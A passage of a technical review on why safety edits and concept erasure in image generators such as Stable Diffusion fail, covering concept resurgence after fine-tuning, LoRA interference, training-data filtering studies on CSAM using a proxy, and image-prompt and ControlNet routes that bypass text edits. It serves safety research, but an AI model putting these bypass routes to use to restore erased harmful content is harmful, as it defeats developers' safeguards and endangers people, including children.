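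Research on combining LoRAs is mostly about picture quality, but it also shows that LoRAs interfere with one another. *LILAC* (Lupaşcu, Ripa and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRAs that each reproduce one person. The average overlap between their weight updates was 0.106, where 0 means no shared directions, compared with 0.020 for random updates of the same size. Adding such LoRAs together blends faces and makes one subject's style leak into another.

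*Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) attributes this to the small number of directions a LoRA can use. Different LoRAs tend to change the same dominant directions of the base model, whereas full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, can spread its changes more widely. *NP-LoRA* (2025) describes the same interference between subject LoRAs and style LoRAs.

*MORE* (2026), which studies FLUX.1-dev, identifies another cause. LoRA creators usually choose a trigger word that users type to generate the new subject, and many choose the same word. A word meant for one subject can then activate several LoRAs.

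If LoRAs overlap in direction with one another, some may also overlap with a safety edit, but these quality studies do not show whether they do. Lupaşcu and colleagues avoid adding LoRAs together by drawing subjects one at a time, with only one LoRA loaded for each. That would also make safety testing easier, since each LoRA would be combined only with the base model, though every step after the first would start from an existing picture.

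### Retraining on purpose

A person who wants erased content back can train the edited model on pictures of it. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) did this to models edited with ESD and UCE and recovered much of what both methods had removed. They used ordinary fine-tuning of the denoiser rather than a LoRA.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a similar test that trained LoRAs and kept the edited weights frozen. Six methods had erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4. After the LoRA training, the style was still absent from 72.5% of pictures for AdvUnlearn, down from 92%. For ESD, UCE and two other methods, the figure was between 1.5% and 18.5%. For CeFlune, the paper's own method, it fell from 99% to 0%, so a near-perfect score at release did not mean the erasure would last.

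These results fit the earlier evidence that many edits leave most of a concept in the weights, but the training pictures can also teach a concept from scratch. To show that the concept survived the edit, researchers would need to find that an edited model learns it faster than a comparable model that was never trained on it.

### Return after unrelated training

Concept resurgence is the return of erased content after later training that did not target that content. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues named the effect in *Unstable Unlearning* (first posted in October 2024). They tested it with seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and repeated part of the work on version 2.1.

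Besides ESD and UCE, the tests covered MACE, which combines a closed-form edit with LoRA training. SDD trains the model to treat the unwanted concept like an empty prompt, and EraseDiff has a similar aim but uses a different optimisation method. SalUn and SHS first find the weights that matter most to the concept, then retrain them.

The team tested each method on four tasks: erasing 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content (hate, self-harm, violence and harassment). They then trained the edited models on harmless material of the same general kind, such as celebrities who were not on the erased list, or pictures from prompts that had never produced anything inappropriate.

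Automatic classifiers tested for the erased content before and after this training. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. A score of 0 means the classifier never detected the content, and 1 means it always did.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.000 → 0.355 | not reported |
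| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.000 → 0.367 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
| SHS | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.000 → 0.133 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |
| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.100 → 0.267 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

ESD lost almost all of its effect on celebrities. Its result is close to that of the unedited model, in whose pictures the same detector recognises more than 99% of celebrities. MACE lost part of its effect and UCE almost none.

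Some of the other figures are weaker evidence about resurgence. SalUn had hardly removed the objects or the unsafe content in the first place, and UCE's score on unsafe content stayed steady mostly because the erasure never worked. The Iron Man scores are based on few prompts and have wide margins of error. The paper describes a modest return of erased content for MACE on all four tasks, but MACE's score on objects fell slightly.

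All the "after" scores except UCE's come from LoRA training. The team used full fine-tuning for UCE because a LoRA had produced no sign of the erased content returning. UCE's small increases are therefore not directly comparable with the results for the other six methods.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the team reported results only for ESD, SDD and UCE. Recognition of erased celebrities rose from 0.291 to 0.929 for ESD and from 0.002 to 0.004 for UCE. ESD's score for unsafe content rose from 0.155 to 0.780, but the erased Iron Man concept did not return. With ESD, but not with the other six methods, erased content also returned much more strongly as the team erased more concepts at once.

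Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE holds up because it ties a celebrity's name directly to something general, such as "a person". Training on other celebrities, whose captions contain other names, would do little to restore the original link. This would also explain why UCE did so badly in Lu and colleagues' tests against learned embeddings, which bypass the name.

The team also found a rarer fault, in which erased content appeared unrequested. After the extra training, a model that could no longer draw cars on request sometimes drew one when the prompt asked for an aeroplane. New cases of this kind appeared in fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts for every method, and in none for SalUn, SHS and EraseDiff. Even a low rate matters to someone who publishes pictures without checking each one.

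### Why unrelated training can undo an edit

To explain the effect, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a much simpler denoiser, which consists of a single matrix $W$. They assume that the erasure worked perfectly, so $W$ produces nothing in a set of erased directions, $C$. New training changes $W$ along the gradient of its error, and the gradients from the new pictures span another set of directions, $S$. If the two sets overlap, part of each change falls within $C$. The paper gives a lower limit for that part:

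$$\bigl\|P_C\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t\bigr\|_F\;\ge\;2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\lambda_{\min}(P_SP_CP_S)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the training error at step $t$, and $P_C$ and $P_S$ keep only the part of a vector that lies in $C$ and $S$ respectively. The left side is the size of the gradient within the erased directions. $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise in the image, so the limit is highest at the noisiest steps. $\gamma$ measures the overlap between $C$ and $S$, from 0 for none to 1 when $S$ lies entirely within $C$. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that the return of some erased content is inevitable whenever this overlap is above zero.

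Suppose a model has two weights, (1, 1), and the second carries the concept a developer wants to erase. The developer sets it to zero, leaving (1, 0).

A user then trains the model on harmless pictures with features (0.8, 0.6). The model's response to them is 0.8 times the first weight plus 0.6 times the second. The erasure lowered this response from the correct value of 1.4 to 0.8.

Training corrects this error by moving the weights in the direction of the features, (0.8, 0.6), until the response is 1.4 again, which happens at (1.48, 0.36). The second weight has regained 36% of its old value, although the user never showed the model the erased concept. In this example $\gamma$ is also 0.36, the square of 0.6.

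If the harmless pictures had features (1, 0), the erasure would not have changed the response to them, so there would be no error to correct and the erased content would not return.

The example suggests that erased content can return as a side effect when later training repairs damage the erasure did to neighbouring concepts. If the erasure left those concepts intact, there is no such damage to repair. UCE's results on celebrities are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

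The paper also finds that even a small gradient can change the weights a lot if the new pictures vary little in the erased directions, because such pictures do little to constrain the weights in those directions.

The theory assumes a linear denoiser, but real denoisers are not linear, as Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge. In addition, the formula supports their claim of an inevitable return only when every direction of the new training overlaps with the erased ones, as in the example. $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap for any direction in $S$, so a single direction at right angles to $C$ makes it zero, and the formula then guarantees nothing.

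### Training the safety module separately

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, found direct signs of cancellation. They used ESD to suppress nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the result on harmless Pokémon pictures. Some edits and some later training used LoRAs, and the rest used full fine-tuning, which made a large difference:

| Safety edit | Later training | Unsafe pictures before | Unsafe pictures after |
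|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning | 9.2% | 13.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | LoRA | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.9% | 20.0% |

A LoRA barely affected an edit made by full fine-tuning, but when the edit was itself a LoRA, the share of unsafe images rose fivefold. Unsafe images also became more common early in training, before the model had learned the Pokémon style.

To see what the Pokémon LoRA had learned, the team subtracted it from the unedited model. The model then produced less nudity, even with explicit prompts. The Pokémon LoRA had apparently learned to undo part of the safety LoRA, as in the toy case above.

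This creates a problem when people share files, because someone could make a LoRA that increases harmful output and have no reason to suspect it. The team trained a LoRA on pictures of sports shoes using the safety-edited model, then loaded it into the original model. About 62% of the resulting pictures were harmful, compared with 32% for a LoRA trained on the same shoes without the safety edit.

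Kim and colleagues' remedy, Modular LoRA, keeps the two kinds of training apart. The developer stores the safety edit as a LoRA, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$, and removes it while the user trains a style LoRA, $\Delta W_{\text{style}}$. The software adds both when it generates pictures:

$$W'=W_0+\Delta W_{\text{safe}}+\Delta W_{\text{style}}$$

The style LoRA is trained without the safety edit present, so nothing in its training would lead it to reverse that edit. The next table shows the percentage of generated pictures with exposed body parts, averaged over three training sets of harmless cartoon and anime pictures. The unedited model scored 56.5% before the same training and 50.8% after it.

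| Method | How the team trained it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Full fine-tuning | 11.5 | 27.4 |
| ESD | LoRA on top of LoRA | 4.5 | 17.1 |
| ESD | Separate LoRAs | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| SDD | Full fine-tuning | 4.3 | 24.8 |
| SDD | LoRA on top of LoRA | 3.7 | 29.1 |
| SDD | Separate LoRAs | 3.7 | 1.8 |

Separate training worked less well for a broader category of harmful images. With ESD, the share of images that a classifier judged inappropriate still rose from 41.4% to 48.7%, compared with the 66.6% it reached when the team trained one LoRA on top of the other.

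The method suits a company that trains custom models for its customers, because the company can reattach the safety LoRA every time. With open weights, a user who removes the safety LoRA for training can simply leave it off. The method also relies on the two updates not interfering when the software adds them. They interfered little in these tests, but that result may not hold for a user who loads five LoRAs from five authors.

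Kim and colleagues found that a LoRA barely affected an edit made by full fine-tuning, which seems to conflict with Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests, where LoRA training brought erased celebrities back almost completely. The choice of training pictures probably explains much of the difference. Kim and colleagues used Pokémon, which have little in common with nudity, whereas celebrity portraits resemble one another, and Suriyakumar and colleagues had erased 100 people at once. When Kim and colleagues trained one LoRA on top of another, anime drawings on the border between safe and unsafe brought back about twice as much nudity as Pokémon did.

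A small LoRA trained on a subject distant from the erased content often restores little of that content on plain prompts. In *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a LoRA trained on a dog raised the share of pictures showing an erased gun by at most 14 percentage points. By the same reasoning, a likeness LoRA, which is trained on portraits, is more likely than a landscape-style LoRA to bring back erased celebrities.

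Nearly all of these figures come from early versions of Stable Diffusion, but Kim and colleagues also trained a LoRA for FLUX.1 on the Pokémon pictures. The share of its output with artists' signatures rose from 3% to 25%, although the training pictures contained none. The model also drew more undressed figures. The test shows that harmless training can bring out suppressed or rare content in a newer model. It doesn't show which safeguard failed, because the developer had not published what safety training FLUX.1 had received.

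## Filtered training data and later fine-tuning

Erased concepts can return because many erasure methods leave much of the concept in the weights. Filtering the training data should avoid this problem, since a model never trained on a concept has nothing to recover. Adding the concept would mean teaching it from scratch, which should take more effort than reversing an erasure.

The best evidence for this comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to hazardous biology from the training text of several models, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added after training, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. However, they could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

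O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in only a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Visual concepts do not fit neatly into either group. A picture of one thing shares shapes, textures and lighting with pictures of many others, so a model can learn most of what it needs to draw something absent from its training data.

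### Combining concepts learned separately

An image generator can draw an astronaut on a horse even if no training picture showed one, because it has learned about astronauts and horses separately. This ability, called composition, is a large part of what makes generators useful. It also means that a model may still produce an unwanted combination even if developers remove every example of it from the training data.

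For this reason, removing known CSAM from the training data is necessary but not enough. In *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), the child-safety non-profit Thorn advises developers of open models not to train a model on both pictures of children and adult sexual content. Thorn expects this separation to make misuse significantly harder, even after fine-tuning, but warns that too much filtering could weaken a model's other abilities.

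### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that letting the model generate both children and pornography would be disastrous, so the company had to block one of them (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*). The company chose to remove adult content from the training data, using an automatic detector with a threshold that Microsoft's page for version 2.1 describes as conservative.

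The detector also rejected many harmless pictures. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter sharply reduced the number of people in the training data, and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a less aggressive filter. The Decoder reported that Mostaque told critics they could fine-tune the model on the kind of content the company had removed. The company evidently did not regard its filter as a barrier to fine-tuning.

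Later tests, including the one by Gandikota and colleagues, found that the filter had reduced sexual content without eliminating it. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, used prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures, most of them sexual. A checker flagged 20.9% of the pictures from version 1.5, 14.4% from version 2.1 and 11.3% from SDXL. Version 2.1 responded less to explicit words but still drew nude figures for some art-related prompts. The further improvement in SDXL may also come from filtering, but its developers did not disclose the training data.

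A filter can also miss material that nobody intended to include. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports many hundreds of instances of illegal material in LAION-5B, a huge public dataset from which Stability AI drew training images.

Earlier models can also remain in use after a filtered version is released. A Partnership on AI case study (2024) describes people still using an earlier, unfiltered Stable Diffusion model to produce abuse material two years after its release.

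### How much the training pictures matter

Successive versions of Stable Diffusion differ in many ways besides their training data. For *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues therefore trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter generator several times, varying only the training images. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which also provided computing resources.

The team tested each version on 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 prompts for unsafe content, including violence, nudity, hate and self-harm. For the versions trained on about 8 million pictures, the table gives the percentage of generated pictures that a classifier labelled unsafe.

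| Unsafe share of training pictures | Ordinary prompts | Prompts seeking unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | 18.3 |
| 1.2% | 0.9 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 28.2 |
| 9.6% | 0.5 | 29.2 |

Filtering made no measurable difference for ordinary prompts. It reduced unsafe images for other prompts, but the model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe ones almost a fifth of the time.

One possible explanation is that the classifier missed some unsafe training pictures. To test this, the team removed every picture that any of four classifiers flagged and retrained the model. The unsafe rate over all 10,000 prompts fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. Replacing the text encoder with one trained to suppress unsafe meanings had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to composition, in which the model combines safe parts into an unsafe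 whole. They inferred this by ruling out other causes and did not observe it happening.

Filtering affected nudity and sexual content the most, and had no consistent effect on hate or self-harm. Whether a scene is hateful often depends on context, so a model may be able to draw a hateful scene without having trained on hateful pictures. This may help explain why the unsafe rate rose by about six percentage points a year across 17 open models released between 2022 and early 2026, while the rate for nudity stayed flat. Developers may be filtering little besides nudity, but newer models are also better at drawing whatever a prompt describes.

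The team then fine-tuned each version on a small set of attractive, entirely safe pictures. The fully filtered model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, close to the 26.4% that the least filtered model had scored before fine-tuning. The least filtered model's rate also rose, so the fully filtered model still had the lower rate, but the gap shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. Concept resurgence cannot explain the rise, since nobody had erased any concepts from these models. The researchers suggest that the measured rate rose because fine-tuning made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic.

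### Counting attempts

A percentage of unsafe pictures does not directly show how much work a determined person would have to do. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, measure that work with a "security game", a type of definition borrowed from cryptography. A user can first adapt the model $M$ by some method $T$, or leave it alone. The user then supplies a prompt $p$ and starting noise $z$, and the adapted model generates a picture:

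$$x=T(M)(p,z)$$

The user wins if $x$ has the properties the user wanted, such as a subject, a style or a resemblance to a particular person.

Let $r$ be the probability of winning with one picture. The probability of losing $n$ times in a row is $(1-r)^n$, so the probability of winning at least once is $1-(1-r)^n$. The measure of difficulty is the smallest $n$ for which

$$1-(1-r)^n\ge\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a target probability, which the researchers set at 95%.

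Suppose a model draws a recognisable purple teapot in one picture out of four, so $r=0.25$. After 10 attempts the chance of at least one teapot is $1-0.75^{10}$, or 94.4%. After 11 it is 95.8%, so $n=11$. If a filter reduced $r$ to 0.01, $n$ would rise to 299. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is only roughly true of a person who learns from failures.

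### Models trained without pictures of children

Creţu and colleagues could not legally or ethically test whether a model could generate CSAM, so they used "a child wearing glasses" as a lawful proxy. They removed images of children from the training data, kept images of glasses, and tested whether the model could still generate a child wearing glasses. They filtered out children rather than "sexually explicit conduct" because the latter is harder to define, and a filter needs a clear target. An earlier team had removed all people from a model's training data and could not then prompt it to generate any, but few users would want such a model.

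The researchers compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best detected 93.9% of the pictures with children and wrongly flagged 35% of those without. A miss rate of 6% would leave millions of pictures of children in a collection of billions. In a second collection of 34 million pictures, the same detector found only 87.3% of those with children and missed about 519,000.

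The team trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of both collections, and human raters judged the results. Filtering made it only modestly harder to obtain a picture of a child wearing glasses. Even in the harder case, 12 attempts gave a 95% chance of success, which implies a success rate of 22% to 24% per attempt.

Among the pictures that counted as successes, raters judged the children from filtered models to be more than seven years older, on average, than those from unfiltered models, and many looked like teenagers. The number of attempts does not measure this difference.

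The filtered models lost some of their generality. Overall picture-quality scores hardly changed, but the model trained on the larger filtered collection, of pictures with faces, had more trouble drawing playgrounds. It also drew mothers as older and more often drew women in the style of paintings or other artwork. A filter with fewer false alarms corrected some of these changes but introduced others in the model trained on the smaller collection.

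Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from filtering, but they removed only about 1% of the pictures, whereas Creţu's team removed more than a quarter. Friedrich's team also relied on overall scores, which can hide damage to individual concepts.

### When users can change the weights

Fine-tuning removed most of the protection. For one collection, a user of the filtered model needed one more attempt than a user of the unfiltered model, and for the other, both needed the same number. The difference in apparent age shrank to about three years. The researchers also trained models to reproduce particular individuals and found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models, though this part of the study used few pictures and only five raters.

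These filters were imperfect, so some images of children remained in the training data. To test whether a perfect filter would work, the team used Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. The model could not draw the character from its name or from descriptions. After further training on pictures of Sprigatito, the model generated 100 pictures, of which 87 showed the character wearing glasses. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for kitten, which might have helped, but the count was still 85 when the name was scrambled.

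Sprigatito is an easy case because the model could already generate cats and cartoons. A concept might be much harder to add if the training data contained nothing similar. But removing everything similar to a concept would make the model far less useful than removing the concept alone.

This difference may explain why filtering held up better in language models. O'Brien and colleagues note that good training material on hazardous biology is expensive to assemble, citing a cost of over $200,000 for the research dataset they used. Pictures of a popular character are free and easy to find, and a model that can already draw cats needs to learn little more to draw a cat character.

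Creţu and colleagues express the total effort as time. A defence succeeds against a given approach if

$$t_1+t_2\,n\ge t_{\max}$$

where $t_1$ is the time it takes to adapt the model, $t_2$ is the time to generate and judge one picture, and $t_{\max}$ is a period long enough to count as safe, such as 20 years.

If a company hosts a model and does not let customers adapt it, the adaptation time $t_1$ is zero and security depends on the number of attempts, $n$. With open weights, a user can spend time adapting the model to reduce $n$. Suppose a filter lowers the teapot's success rate to one in a thousand. A user would need 2,995 attempts, or about four hours at five seconds each. If adapting the model restores the rate to one in four, the user would need only 11 attempts, which take less than a minute. Almost all the effort then goes into adaptation, so a filter that makes prompting much harder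 achieves little if adaptation is still easy. The researchers argue that adapting a secure open model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch, but in their tests it took far less.

The formula also assumes that each user works alone. Once someone has adapted a model and shared the result as a LoRA, everyone else can skip that work, and their $t_1$ is little more than the time to download a small file.

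The researchers conclude that current filters for pictures of children give limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. "None" is slightly too strong, because some difference in apparent age survived fine-tuning, and the filter still affects users who don't fine-tune an open model. But their results support the conclusion for users who are willing to fine-tune.

### Reasons to filter anyway

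Filtering makes misuse harder for people who only type prompts, whatever software they use. Removing illegal pictures also helps because a model cannot memorise and reproduce a specific picture that was never in its training data, even if it can combine other concepts into a similar one. According to Thorn, filtering also makes innocent prompts less likely to produce abusive content.

Hosted services gain more from filtering, since their customers usually cannot change the weights. Each additional attempt gives the company's prompt filter and output checker another chance to catch the user, although a user could spread attempts over several accounts. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering only on its own, so how much it adds to a service's other protections is unknown.

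### What the glasses test leaves out

Glasses hardly change a picture of a child, and the pictures in the study showed faces and clothed people. CSAM is more complex, so it might be harder for a filtered model to produce than the proxy, and the results could understate how well filtering works. The researchers chose glasses because wearing them can affect how recognisable a person is, but acknowledge that they cannot legally check the comparison.

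The models were also small by commercial standards. Creţu's team expects filtering to work less well at larger scale, because more pictures of children would slip through, and the model trained on the larger collection needed fewer attempts. But a higher share of such pictures remained in that collection after filtering, roughly 2% compared with 0.6%. Friedrich and colleagues found that the share matters more than the number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to an unsafe rate of 26.2% when they were part of a collection of 1 million and 20.6% when they were part of one of 8 million. A commercial developer with a better detector might therefore do better than Creţu's study suggests against people who only write prompts, but the Sprigatito test gives little reason to expect the same against people who fine-tune.

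## Image prompts and control maps

Unlike LoRAs and other fine-tuning, image-prompt adapters and control networks don't change the base model's weights. They give the denoiser information through a route other than the text prompt, so an erasure that covers only the text route may have little effect on that information.

### How IP-Adapter works

*IP-Adapter* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces an add-on that lets Stable Diffusion take a picture as a prompt, with or without text. CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, summarises the reference picture as one list of numbers. A small network turns that list into four vectors of the same length as the text vectors, and these act like extra words in the prompt.

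The four vectors enter the denoiser through new layers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, and IP-Adapter places a second one beside each. The new layer shares the queries $Q$ with the text layer but has its own matrices, $W'_K$ and $W'_V$. If $c_{\text{img}}$ holds the picture's vectors, then $K'=c_{\text{img}}W'_K$ and $V'=c_{\text{img}}W'_V$, and the software adds the two results:

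$$Z=\underbrace{\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V}_{Z_{\text{text}}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V'}_{Z_{\text{image}}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the image prompt influences the output. At zero, the model behaves as if the adapter were absent. Training adjusts only the new matrices and the small network, about 22 million parameters in total.

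Some earlier adapters joined the picture's vectors to the text's and sent both through the existing text matrices. Those matrices were trained to process words, so they lost much of the picture's detail. The CLIP similarity between the output and the reference picture, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.828 for IP-Adapter and between 0.616 and 0.736 for the three earlier adapters in the comparison. IP-Adapter's separate matrices made it better, but they also let the picture bypass the part of the model that UCE edits.

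Because the base model stays frozen during training, one adapter works with many related models. Ye and colleagues trained their adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used it on version 1.4 and on three models that others had fine-tuned from 1.5. A model with an erased concept is also a fine-tuned version of its base, so the same adapter should work with it too.

### Why editing the text matrices is not enough

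UCE changes $W_K$ and $W_V$, and neither appears in $Z_{\text{image}}$. The toy case from the earlier sections shows the consequence. Suppose the prompt is "Van Gogh", the reference picture is one of his paintings, and each supplies a single vector, (1, 1), whose second number carries the style. With only one vector in each term, the softmax gives it a weight of 1, so each term is just that vector multiplied by its value matrix. Suppose also that both value matrices leave vectors unchanged and that $\lambda=1$. Then

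$$Z=(1,1)+(1,1)=(2,2)$$

UCE's edit sends the text vector to (1, 0), which gives

$$Z=(1,0)+(1,1)=(2,1)$$

The prompt no longer contributes any style, but the picture contributes as much as before.

In a real model the separation is less complete, because the edit changes the features that later layers use to compute $Q$ and so shifts their image terms somewhat. But UCE does nothing to make that shift remove the concept. The adapter only passes features to the denoiser, which has to turn them into a picture, so an image prompt should recover more of a concept from a model that steers away from it than from one that has lost the ability to draw it.

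Other erasure methods edit different parts of the model. Most of those that use fine-tuning update the attention layers or a small adapter, according to *OPSD-Erase* (2026). AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder, which an image prompt skips, so its edit cannot change the vectors that the picture supplies. ESD-x retrains the cross-attention layers, including the queries that IP-Adapter shares, and ESD-u retrains layers that process text and picture information after the two are added together. *ForceForget* (2026) describes earlier work that used pictures to edit self-attention, in which parts of the image exchange information without any text. Edits outside the text matrices are more likely to affect an image prompt, though their developers usually train them with text prompts alone.

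### How ControlNet works

To build ControlNet, Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start from a block of the denoiser, $F$, with weights $\Theta$. They lock those weights and train a copy of the block, with weights $\Theta_c$, that also receives the features $m$ of a pose, outline or depth map:

$$y=F(x;\Theta)+\mathcal{Z}_2\bigl(F(x+\mathcal{Z}_1(m);\Theta_c)\bigr)$$

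Here $x$ is the block's input and $y$ is its output. $\mathcal{Z}_1$ and $\mathcal{Z}_2$ are "zero convolutions", simple layers whose weights all start at zero. The second term is therefore zero at first, so the model produces the same images as before. Training gradually increases the copy's influence, which protects the base model's abilities from the random signals that a new network would otherwise add.

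In Stable Diffusion, ControlNet copies the middle block and the half of the U-Net that shrinks the latent, then adds the copy's signals to the half that enlarges it. The copied blocks contain cross-attention layers, so the copy processes the prompt as well as the map. A ControlNet trained on the original base model has text matrices that never received the developer's safety edit, so attaching it to a model edited with UCE would give the prompt a second, unedited route into the denoiser. How much of an erased concept could return this way is unknown. The effect may be limited because ControlNet's training mainly rewards following the map and the enlarging half of the U-Net still has its edited layers.

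### Appearance and layout

An image prompt supplies appearance and content, such as colours, textures, objects and painting style. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter produces images similar to the reference but does not reliably reproduce the same subject. A version with 16 vectors stays closer to the reference and picks up some of its layout. Chen, Dong and Xie (2025) found in *Mind the Trojan Horse* that an image prompt can carry unsafe content that the user did not intend.

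A control map mostly supplies positions and shapes, so it can preserve an image's layout while the image generator replaces the style. *VISUALERASE* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used outline and depth maps in this way to turn Van Gogh paintings into realistic pictures of the same scenes. It used the same kinds of map to replace the face in a celebrity's portrait while keeping the pose and expression.

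But a map can also convey what it depicts. Zhang and colleagues left out the prompt for half of ControlNet's training examples so that the network would learn to recognise what a map showed. ControlNet can draw a plausible scene from a map alone. An outline of a church can be enough to identify the building, but a pose skeleton gives little indication of who the person is.

Image prompts and control maps should therefore affect an erased concept differently. A Van Gogh painting used as an image prompt can supply his colours and brushwork directly. If the control map is an outline, the style has to come from elsewhere, usually the text prompt, where the erasure still has some effect. Control maps are more likely to help restore erased concepts that people recognise by shape.

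### Tests of erased models with visual input

Hardly anyone has tested these predictions directly. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) compares erasure methods across text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents (starting noise worked out from a picture). It does not cover IP-Adapter or ControlNet, and neither do the main tests of Co-Erasing and VisualErase, the two best-known erasure methods that train on pictures. The predictions about ControlNet in particular are inferred from its design.

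The inpainting test by Lu and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that editing layers beyond cross-attention makes a model less responsive to visual cues. UCE, RECE and ESD-x, which edit only cross-attention, scored between 26.3 and 26.9 on how well the filled area matched the erased concept, compared with 29.5 for the unedited model. ESD-u, which trains the other layers, scored 23.9.

Gradient ascent had resisted learned embeddings far better than ESD-u but did slightly worse here, at 24.8. Inpainting is only a rough substitute for an image prompt, because the surrounding picture reaches the denoiser through the latent and not through added attention layers.

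### Erasing with pictures as well as words

*One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Co-Erasing, which adds pictures to ESD's training. The original model first generates pictures of the unwanted concept. During training, the denoiser receives these pictures through a branch borrowed from IP-Adapter, along with the concept's name, and ESD's formula pushes the model away from both. The developer removes the branch afterwards, so the finished model has the same structure as before.

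A picture of a church may also contain trees, and the training could damage the model's ability to draw those too. Co-Erasing therefore compares the picture's features with the word "church" and emphasises the ones that match, such as a cross or Gothic windows. The next table shows the results for nudity. The middle columns give the percentage of attempts that produced nudity, and the last column gives how far the images are from real photographs (lower is better).

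| What the training used | Ordinary test prompts | Optimised prompts | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 20.4 | 76.1 | 17.3 |
| Ten words | 3.4 | 29.7 | 17.8 |
| One word and pictures | 4.3 | 32.6 | 23.0 |
| One word and refined pictures | 0.9 | 17.0 | 18.8 |

The pictures helped considerably, but ten words did about as well as unrefined pictures and harmed quality less. The paper's figures show steady improvement up to ten words, the most tested, although the paper argues that text alone soon stops helping.

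Co-Erasing can also remove too much. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then asked it for pictures of cameras. A classifier recognised cameras in 92.5% of the original model's pictures, but in only 39.7% after Co-Erasing, compared with 68.3% after ESD and 87.3% after UCE. Recognition rates for phones and umbrellas fell too. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to avoid shapes and settings in the training pictures that other objects share.

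The paper's own method, TICoE, blends many phrasings of the concept and analyses the training pictures at several scales. It preserved cameras in 92.1% of pictures, and optimised prompts recovered the gun in 2% of attempts. The recovery rate rose to 38% without the blended phrasings and to 16% without the multi-scale analysis, so the phrasings contributed more to preventing recovery.

These tests may understate how much the pictures help, since they look for the erased concept by varying text. Co-Erasing trains the model against nearly the same signal that IP-Adapter supplies, so attaching IP-Adapter to the finished model would be an obvious further test. The method also needs pictures of whatever the developer wants to remove, so it can't be used directly on child sexual abuse material.

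### Redirecting the picture itself

VisualErase, which Xiang and colleagues published in October 2026, teaches the denoiser to turn a noisy picture containing the concept into a similar picture without it. Each training example pairs a source picture with an edited counterpart, such as a Van Gogh painting and a realistic version of the same scene. Let $z_{\text{src}}$ and $z_{\text{ref}}$ be their latents. The training program mixes the source with noise $\epsilon$:

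$$z_t=a_t z_{\text{src}}+b_t\epsilon$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the amounts of picture and noise at step $t$. If the denoiser estimates the noise as $\hat\epsilon$, the clean picture it implies is $(z_t-b_t\hat\epsilon)/a_t$. Setting that equal to $z_{\text{ref}}$ and solving for $\hat\epsilon$ gives the training target:

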